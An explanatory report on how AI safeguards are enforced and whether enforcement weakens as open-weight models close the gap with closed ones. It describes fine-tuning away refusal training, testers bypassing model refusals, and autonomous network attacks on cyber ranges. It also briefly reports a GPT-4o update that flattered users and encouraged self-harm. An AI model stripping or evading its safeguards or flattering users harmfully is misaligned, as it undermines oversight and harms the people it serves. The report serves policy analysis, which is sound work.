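# Does frontier AI safety get harder to enforce as open-weight models approach the frontier?

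## What are open-weight models, and how is safety enforced on an AI model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat app or an API (a way for other software to send it requests). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are closed.

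Much of AI safety in practice rests on that control. A developer can block a request for help with a weapon, or ban the account behind it, because the request has to pass through its servers. A downloaded model runs on the user's own servers, so the developer can do neither. This mattered less while open-weight models were weak, but they have come close to the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model in December 2026 matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached about three months earlier, though developers may have stronger models that they haven't released. This raises the concern that safeguards on closed models will protect less as the gap shrinks.

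### Weights, and what "open" covers

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into its architecture, its parameters (which include the weights) and the code for running it. The architecture fixes the order of the calculations. The code splits a user's text into small units called tokens, converts them to numbers and multiplies these by the weights in layer after layer. The final layer gives a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens of text to improve these predictions. The model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain questions about chemistry are both stored in the same weights, so the file has no separate safety component that a developer could lock.

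These files can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A single machine with consumer graphics cards can't realistically run it. A well-off hobbyist can run some other models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters running on two Apple desktop computers. People without suitable hardware can rent computers or use a company that runs the model for them.

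"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its definition of open-source AI on 28 October 2024. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), developers must let people use, study, modify and share the system, and must publish the complete code used to train and run it. They must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they can keep the data itself private.

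Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable model releases and found none with the account of training data that OSI asks for. Mozilla's example of a fully open model comes from a Swiss public consortium, which trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

Headlines and company announcements often call open-weight models "open source" anyway. When the OSI definition came out, The Decoder noted that Meta's Llama models didn't meet it because Meta kept the training data private and restricted what users could do. The title of the ITHome report has both terms, "open weights" for what Moonshot released and "open-source" for the ranking that the model topped. DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese developer, says that it "open-source[s]" its models. It released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, as Franzen (2026) reported for VentureBeat.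 The MIT licence is a real open-source licence, but applying it to the weights does not by itself provide the training code or the description of the data.

Releasing only a model's weights greatly limits transparency, because nobody can rebuild or fully audit the model from them alone. This limit matters much less for misuse. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the weights are the part that matters for risk management, since they are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

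As of December 2026, the main Chinese developers of open-weight models are Moonshot (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi (MiMo). The main developers elsewhere include Mistral in France and Meta, Amazon and OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models but keeps its flagship closed. On 3 December, Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among all open-weight models and Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, first among the American ones. Meta had claimed the top American position for Muse Spark Open seven weeks earlier.

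### The protections on a closed model

Model-level safeguards are protections in the weights themselves. System-level safeguards surround the model and run on its operator's servers. A closed model normally has both, and they take effect at different stages of its life cycle.

Before training, the developer chooses the data and can leave out, for example, technical material on dangerous pathogens. Later in training, it teaches the model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Once the model is in service, one classifier (usually a smaller model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable) checks each request, and another checks each answer. The developer also monitors use over time, because someone can spread a harmful project over many requests that look innocent individually. It can verify customers' identities before giving them riskier functions, and it can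 close the accounts of those who break the rules. If a weakness is found after launch, the developer can retrain the model, tighten a classifier for all users at once or, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

Closed models are still not secure, because users find prompts that get past their refusals, as they do with open-weight models. But the developer of a closed model can see some of these attempts and respond, and most of the ways it can respond depend on its holding the weights.

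| Protection | Who operates it on a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Developer, before and during training | Stays in every copy, though further training can add missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | Developer, during training | Stays in every copy until someone trains it away |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer, on its servers | Work only where a host chooses to run them |
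| Monitoring | Developer | A host can watch its own customers; private use is invisible |
| Identity checks | Developer | Apply only to customers of a host that asks |
| Account bans | Developer | A banned user can move to another host or a private copy |
| Later fixes | Developer, for all users at once | Reach only those who choose to install the new version |
| Withdrawal | Developer | Ends the developer's own service; existing copies go on working |

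Filtering harmful material out of the training data is the safeguard that holds up best after release, since a user can't unlock knowledge that the weights don't contain. How well it works seems to depend on the subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one attempt on gpt-oss in which it didn't (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). They consider filtering out hacking knowledge an open problem, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge.

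According to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot saw its model get better at finding software vulnerabilities as it scaled up the later stage of training, and it removed cybersecurity data from both stages for the version it meant to release. On a test that Moonshot designed and ran itself, using recently discovered flaws in widely used software, the unfiltered model solved 90.5% of the problems, the filtered one 81.0%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The filtering therefore removed a small part of the gain over Kimi K3.

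Refusal training is weaker than it looks because the refusals are stored in the same numbers, or weights, as the rest of the model's behavior. A person who has the weights can change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. This costs very little compared with the original training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They write that a user with enough data and effort can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. Researchers are trying to do this, with mixed results. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless purpose.

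Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, and reports strong results. Those results are for the model as Meta released it, but anyone with the weights can train it further.

Refusals did little to hinder the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, when it measured the hacking skills of two leading open-weight models in 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published that July, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused and that the testers got past these refusals without much trouble.

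System-level safeguards fail on private copies of a model because the person running the copy can leave them off. Casper and colleagues still think it worthwhile for developers to publish a classifier alongside the weights. AISI notes that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access to the model, so nobody can apply them to every user after the weights are released. A company that serves an open-weight model to paying customers still controls their access and can use all of these measures on them.

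### Why release cannot be undone

According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability, which it has with a closed model, to detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. After the release, anyone may have copied the files to a private machine, where they work without any connection to the developer.

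In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files. If OpenAI had found a comparable fault in that model, it could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies they had already downloaded.

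A developer can still stop serving an open-weight model through its own API. In September 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro, citing performance and cost, and would redirect all requests for it to the newer V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's API customers thereby lose access to V4-Pro, but people who have the weights can keep running them for as long as they like. AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights, since a hospital or laboratory that builds on such a model knows that no supplier can change it or take it away. For the same reason, a developer can't take the model away from a criminal who has a copy.

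Copies also multiply quickly. Meta put the Muse Spark Open weights on four download sites on the day of release, and seven other companies were already offering the model through their own platforms. Users then share modified versions. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. A model may pass through several people or organizations in several countries before it reaches the person who misuses it, which makes it hard to trace its spread or settle who is responsible.

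A developer can reverse its decision to release a model's weights until it publishes them, and some developers wait before doing so. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* on 23 October 2026, promised the weights by 4 November, and released them that day. For those twelve days the model was in effect closed, and Moonshot could have monitored how people used it, banned some of them or cancelled the release.

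### Who can enforce anything

That leaves three parties with some power to enforce safety: the developer, whoever hosts or serves the model, and the state.

A developer has nearly all of its power over an open-weight model before release, when it decides what the model learns, how much to test it and whether to publish the weights. After release, it relies mainly on the licence. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that Amazon's free licence for Ergo requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy. Moonshot's terms are more commercial. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Large companies may well comply with such a term because they have contracts and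 reputations to lose. Bans on harmful use are much harder to enforce against people who hide what they do. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models even though the licence expressly forbade it.

There are two kinds of hosts. Repositories such as Hugging Face distribute the files and can take them down, which stops new downloads from that site. Cloud companies and specialist firms run the model on their own hardware and sell access to it. They can filter requests, check identities and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model does. Amazon's cloud business, for example, serves models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, so an American company controls many users' access to those Chinese models. More people depend on such companies when a model is larger, because fewer can run it at home. A determined user can still look for a host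 with looser controls, and one with enough money can buy the hardware to run the model themselves.

States can put legal duties on developers and hosts within their jurisdiction, and on organisations that use a model. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, raised concerns about growing American use of Chinese open-weight models. Anews reports that the commission recommended restricting new deployments in critical infrastructure, national security systems and other sensitive applications unless they have independently evaluated safeguards. Such a rule would bind a power company or a government department, which answers to regulators anyway, but it would do little about a private group that already has the weights and its own computers.

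## Why would a smaller gap make safety harder to enforce?

The worry about open-weight models catching up rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Closed models reach a dangerous capability, such as breaking into company networks without human help.
2. Open-weight models reach the same capability after some lag.
3. People who download those models can remove the safeguards.
4. Enforcing safety on a model depends on controlling access to it.

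If all four claims hold, the capability becomes available without enforceable safeguards. The first three are empirical, so evidence could disprove any of them. The fourth is partly a matter of definition, since closing a user's account is a way of controlling access, but it also includes the empirical claim that no other kind of enforcement would work.

### The evidence behind the premises

The strongest evidence that closed models have reached a dangerous capability is in hacking. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges in AISI's latest tests. It finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts and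 an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten.

In December AISI published results from a better-protected network with no planted attack path. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The premise would fail for hacking if models that pass such tests turned out to be unable to break into real networks with people defending them.

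Open-weight models have followed closed ones so far. In July 2026, AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind in hacking. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a similar estimate from Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, in June. But AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

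The premise also depends on developers choosing to publish their weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 cautiously, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Vetted security partners tested the model first, API customers got access later, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The argument would fail if open-weight developers stalled below a dangerous level of capability for years, or reached it and kept their weights private.

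There is already plenty of evidence that people can remove safeguards, including the thousands of modified models that Casper and colleagues counted. Most users don't need the skill to do it themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. To refute the premise that people can remove safeguards, researchers would have to find one that costs about as much to remove as the model cost to train.

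Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that most AI policy and safety ideas assume a small number of companies running proprietary models. Governments can then intervene through those companies' classifiers and identity checks. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* goes further, claiming that for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that run on local hardware have ended both the detection of misuse and the enforcement of guardrails. That seems too strong for the largest open-weight models, which most people can use only through a host.

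Controls outside the model could also make this premise false. A company that makes DNA to order can check its customers and their orders, regardless of which model a customer used to plan an order. If such checks reliably stopped attacks, society could enforce safety without controlling access to any model.

### Why a constant lag is enough

A shrinking gap leaves less time to prepare before open-weight models reach a given level of danger, but they would eventually reach any level that closed models have passed even if the gap stayed constant. Suppose closed models reach some danger level in January 2027 and the gap is always two years. Open-weight models then reach the same level in January 2029. A longer constant gap would only make that date later, and the four premises don't include the length of the gap. People often merge the claim about timing with the claim about danger when they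 say that open-weight models are becoming dangerous because the gap is closing.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how capabilities can spread while the leading developers stay ahead. In its model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing power for training, how much computation each dollar buys, and how efficiently the algorithms use it. As hardware and algorithms improve, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

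These improvements have an "access effect", which makes a given level of performance cheaper so that more developers can reach it. They also have a "performance effect", which lets developers train a better model on the same budget. In the paper's example, a large company acquires a capability first, a mid-sized company later and an individual last. By then, the large company's models are far more capable.

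That example assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. With open weights, the public can use a model as soon as one developer trains it and releases the weights, even if no individual could afford the training.

Helen Toner notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a policy aimed at the frontier has to cover only the few developers who can afford to be there. A policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping novices hack the power grid, has to cover everyone who can obtain a model with that capability, and their number grows every year. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because soil contains traces of it.

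Nuclear weapons are easier to control than downloaded model weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable to some degree because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Downloaded weights don't depend on a similarly scarce material, though the hardware needed to run the largest models partly limits their use.

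In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) largely agree with Toner. They expect restrictions tied to a fixed level of capability to apply to ever smaller developers, and perhaps one day to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Restrictions on whichever models are most capable at the time may remain feasible for longer.

"Gap" can also mean the score gap, which can move in a different direction from the lag. AISI measures the longest hacking tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months at the frontier, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Open-weight models that stay six months behind could handle tasks about 60% as long as frontier models can at the slower rate, but only about 41% as long at the faster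 rate. They would be further behind in relative terms at the faster rate, but would get from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in 14 months instead of 24. A wider score gap therefore does not guarantee that dangerous capabilities will take longer to spread.

### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time defenders have between when a capability appears in closed models and when it becomes available without safeguards. Pilz and colleagues called it a "critical period" in 2023, and Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". Özcan and colleagues apply the idea to open-weight AI as a whole. They think the threats are still comparatively limited, which gives societies a chance to prepare.

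Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by the stage at which they interrupt an attack. A company worried that criminals will use AI to write convincing phishing emails can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which may prevent the attempt. It can train employees to recognise the emails and limit who can open sensitive files, so that an attempt is less likely to succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers to make stolen information less useful. Toner's suggestions for biological threats include stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. Much of this depends more on money and organisation than on AI.

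Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that defenders need nine months to prepare for a new hacking capability, starting when a closed model with that capability is publicly released. They are exposed from the time attackers get an open-weight equivalent until the defences are finished. That period is nine months minus the lag between the two releases, or zero if the lag is nine months or longer. If the closed developer gives defenders the model three months before its public release, the exposure falls by up to three months, as the last column shows.

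| Lag after the closed model's public release | Exposure with no early access | Exposure with three months' early access |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 7 months | 2 months | 0 months |
| 4 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The lags are within the range that AISI has measured since 2025, but the nine-month figure is purely illustrative. Shortening the lag from ten months to nine adds no exposure for these defenders, but each further month lost adds a month of exposure. Each month of early access offsets one month of exposure, so three months fully offset a fall in the lag from ten months to seven or even six.

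A lag measured from the day the closed developer first had the model internally already includes the three months of early access, so adding them would count them twice. Early access helps only the defenders who receive it, so a hospital outside the programme still faces five months of exposure when the lag is four months.

Some developers give defenders early access. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI's successful tests of Mythos Preview used a version that Anthropic had also given to partners. Figueiredo reports that a growing list of financial firms had access by June. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI announced plans for a similar programme.

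Toner says developers can lengthen the window by delaying the spread of a capability, for example by keeping frontier models private for a time, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, because defenders can start work once they know what is coming. She thought the window for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, had already opened, since OpenAI had said its models were close to it. She warns that the window may be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. A new technique could even make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no window.

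The table treats the timing as certain and assumes that attackers wait for an open-weight release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops both assumptions. Sophisticated attackers may steal a closed model's weights, train their own model on its outputs or buy access through an intermediary. Commey gives selected defenders exclusive access for τ years before public release, and calculates the chance that they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the period ends:

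μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here 1/μ is the average time in years that defenders need to deploy protections, and 1/λ is the average time attackers need to find a substitute. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, a year of exclusive access succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it forever would barely help. With Commey's baseline values, about five months for defenders and just over a year for attackers, the success rate is about 70%. Commey chose these values for illustration, but the comparison shows that a long window helps little when defenders are slow.

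### Objections

One objection is that enforcement already fails on closed models. Tse and colleagues accept that the contrast with open weights is "less clean in practice", because customers can use a developer's own fine-tuning service to override a closed model's safeguards. Weights can also leak, as Llama's did a week after Meta began giving them to researchers on request. If safeguards on closed models stopped nobody, a smaller gap would make no difference to enforcement. In the example, defenders without early access would then be exposed for the full nine months, regardless of the lag.

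How far this is true depends on the attacker. A state agency may well obtain a closed model's capabilities by theft or through intermediaries, so an open-weight release gives it little extra capability. Commey contrasts such attackers with opportunistic ones, who have few alternatives and for whom almost all of a released model's capability is new. Even modest obstacles matter to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing a model from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

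But opportunistic attackers can't easily run the largest models, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. These actors are also the most likely to have already found another way to get the same capabilities. The argument is therefore weaker for a model that needs a data centre than for one that runs on a desktop computer, and it gets stronger as smaller models become as capable.

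A second objection is that the capability may do little harm in practice. AISI's December test was artificial in many ways. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff or AI system responding to intrusions, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result didn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI said that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

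This objection is serious, because the argument requires models that are dangerous outside simulations. It has weakened as tests have become more realistic. Between May and December, closed models went from completing ranges with few defences to taking over a hardened one. The harm also depends on the preparations described above, because an attacker with a capable model still has to get past them. Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that safeguard failures seemed to have had relatively limited effects until then, and recommended preparing for larger effects from more advanced systems.

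The third objection is that open-weight models weaken enforcement without making people less safe, because defenders gain from them too. A company can use such a model to search private code for flaws without sending the code to anyone else. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes drafting patches and filtering reports of possible flaws as realistic uses, but notes that a cheap, imprecise model can also create more work by raising false alarms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes the view that open weights help attackers more than defenders.

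Commey's model shows that this disagreement depends on whether attackers or defenders find substitutes for a withheld AI model faster. Suppose the AI model is equally useful to both sides. At Commey's baseline rates, about 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would find a substitute within a year. Release would give new access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so withholding the model would hold back a larger share of defenders. The result would reverse if defenders found substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. Both cases exclude opportunistic attackers, who would add to the attacker side.

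Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Releasing the weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities. With a wider range of values, permanent control came out best in 32.3% of combinations.

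Pilz and colleagues add that defenders can benefit from the score gap itself, because a stronger closed model may find and fix a flaw before a weaker open-weight model can exploit it. This advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling and the followers catch up. It may also be small in fields that favour attackers. For example, even a very capable protein-structure prediction model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

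## How far behind closed models are open ones overall?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed models that the public can use. The newest estimate, by Raschka, is 93 days. Much of the spread comes from differences in method. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, looked two months behind on one set of tests and eight months behind on another.

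### Lag and score gap

People measure the gap as either a lag or a score gap. The lag is how long ago closed models first matched today's best open-weight model. The score gap is the number of points between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same day.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) tracks both the time lag and the score gap. It uses the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis builds from several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks that many models attempt). On 17 June 2026, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had a score of 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, nine points higher.

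This kind of lag measures how long ago closed models reached the level open-weight models have now. Defenders who have just seen a closed model with a new hacking ability want a forecast of how long open-weight models will take to reach it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated both the lag and the forecast for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), another combined score. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

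The same analysis put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, at about 161. If Chinese models stayed on their trend, they would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This forward-looking lag is about twice the backward-looking one but much less certain, with a 90% range of roughly nine to fourteen months. It also assumes that Kimi K3 didn't mark a break in the trend.

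Mythos Preview had no effect on the backward-looking lag because Kimi K3 scored far below it. When a closed developer releases a much more capable model, the score gap widens immediately, but the lag grows only later, if open-weight models take longer than before to reach the new level.

Score gaps have a different weakness because they depend on the scale. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimates of the average gap across leading benchmarks. The gap was 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024, close to zero in February 2025 after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 3.3 in July 2026. Percentages stop at 100, so scores bunch together near the top of a test, where a three-point gap can reflect a large difference in ability.

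*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) used a harder test for the same period, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, and got a different result. Eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, neither R1 nor any other open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's o1 models on WeirdML.

### The main estimates

The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the ECI and has published two estimates of the gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models itself and compares them with American ones. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Ihle (2026) compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

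*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes Mozilla's estimate based on data from METR, a research nonprofit. METR scores a model by how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

| Date | Source | Method | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | Best of each kind | 3 months; about 7 points |
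| May 2026 | CAISI | Own suite, five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro, level with GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | Best of each kind | 4 months; 8 points |
| May 2026 | Ihle | 17 benchmarks | Best of each kind | 4–6 months on public tests; 8–10 on private ones |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
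| July 2026 | CAISI | Own suite, four subjects | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Preliminary ECI | Kimi K3, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | METR task lengths | Trend for each kind | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Earlier scores of closed models | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Raschka also put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. That is nearly twice the overall lag, which measures how far behind the leading Chinese developer is.

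Some commentators said Kimi K3 had closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, published before Moonshot released the weights, relied largely on results from Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. Arena had placed Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the gap had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

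Broader tests didn't support this. Kimi K3 ranked only tenth on Vals Index v2, a benchmark of practical agent work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). In Epoch's early results, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on the difficult FrontierMath problems. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. That gap was shorter than before, but each month of progress now mattered more.

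It's unclear whether the lag has been shrinking. yaroslavvb's tracker shows it falling from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026, while Epoch's average rose slightly, from 3 months to 4. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a post by an AI vendor, found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks stayed almost flat at just under 5 months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to 1 or 2, while the lag in most other subjects drifted up. A tracker weighted toward coding will therefore show open-weight models catching up faster than one weighted toward mathematics or reasoning. The post's full title predicted a frontier open-source model on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka put the best open-source model 93 days behind.

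These lags apply to the largest open-weight models, which run on hardware that few people own. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model in Mozilla's data that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Someone who runs a model at home is therefore further behind than these lags.

### How CAISI gets one score from many tests

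CAISI uses item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. Model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises toward 100% the further ability is above difficulty and falls toward zero the further it is below. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability.

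The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Under the formula, the difference in ability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On the scale CAISI uses for its published scores, a model that is 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a difference of 460 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time (odds of 4), DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve it about 22% of the time (odds of 4/14, or about 0.28). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true factor is probably between 11 and 18.

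The same factor looks much less dramatic on easy tasks:

| GPT-5.5's success rate on a task | DeepSeek V4's expected rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 99% | 88% |

The factor of 14 applies to single tasks, and the differences across whole benchmarks are smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 scored 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 4.4 times V4's. A benchmark usually includes some tasks that almost every model solves and some that almost none does, and both kinds bring the models' overall scores closer together.

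CAISI estimates how far a model lags by finding when American models had about the same ability. V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The ECI also uses item response theory, but scaling01 explains that it works with whole benchmark scores and gives each benchmark two numbers. One is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and the other is how sharply scores rise with ability, which determines how well the benchmark separates models of similar strength. Both methods can compare models that took different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap enough. Both also reduce a model to a single ability score, so a model excellent at coding and poor at mathematics gets a score in between.

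### Why Epoch reports both eight points and four months

Epoch's figures for early 2026 seem inconsistent. Epoch has found that the frontier advances 14 to 15 ECI points a year, and at that rate it takes 6.4 to 6.9 months to gain eight points. Yet Epoch reports a lag of four months.

Epoch AI's definition of catching up explains this. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the last date on which the best model at the time wasn't significantly better. To test this, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score from each sample. It counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Epoch then averaged the lag between the two dates over all the days.

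An open-weight model can pass this test with a lower score. Kimi K2.6, for example, has an ECI score of 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 153.5, but Kimi K2.6 counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5% of samples. Epoch says the average lag would be six months if the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher, which is close to what the eight points suggest. The 5% rule doesn't affect the score gap, which is the average daily difference between the two best scores.

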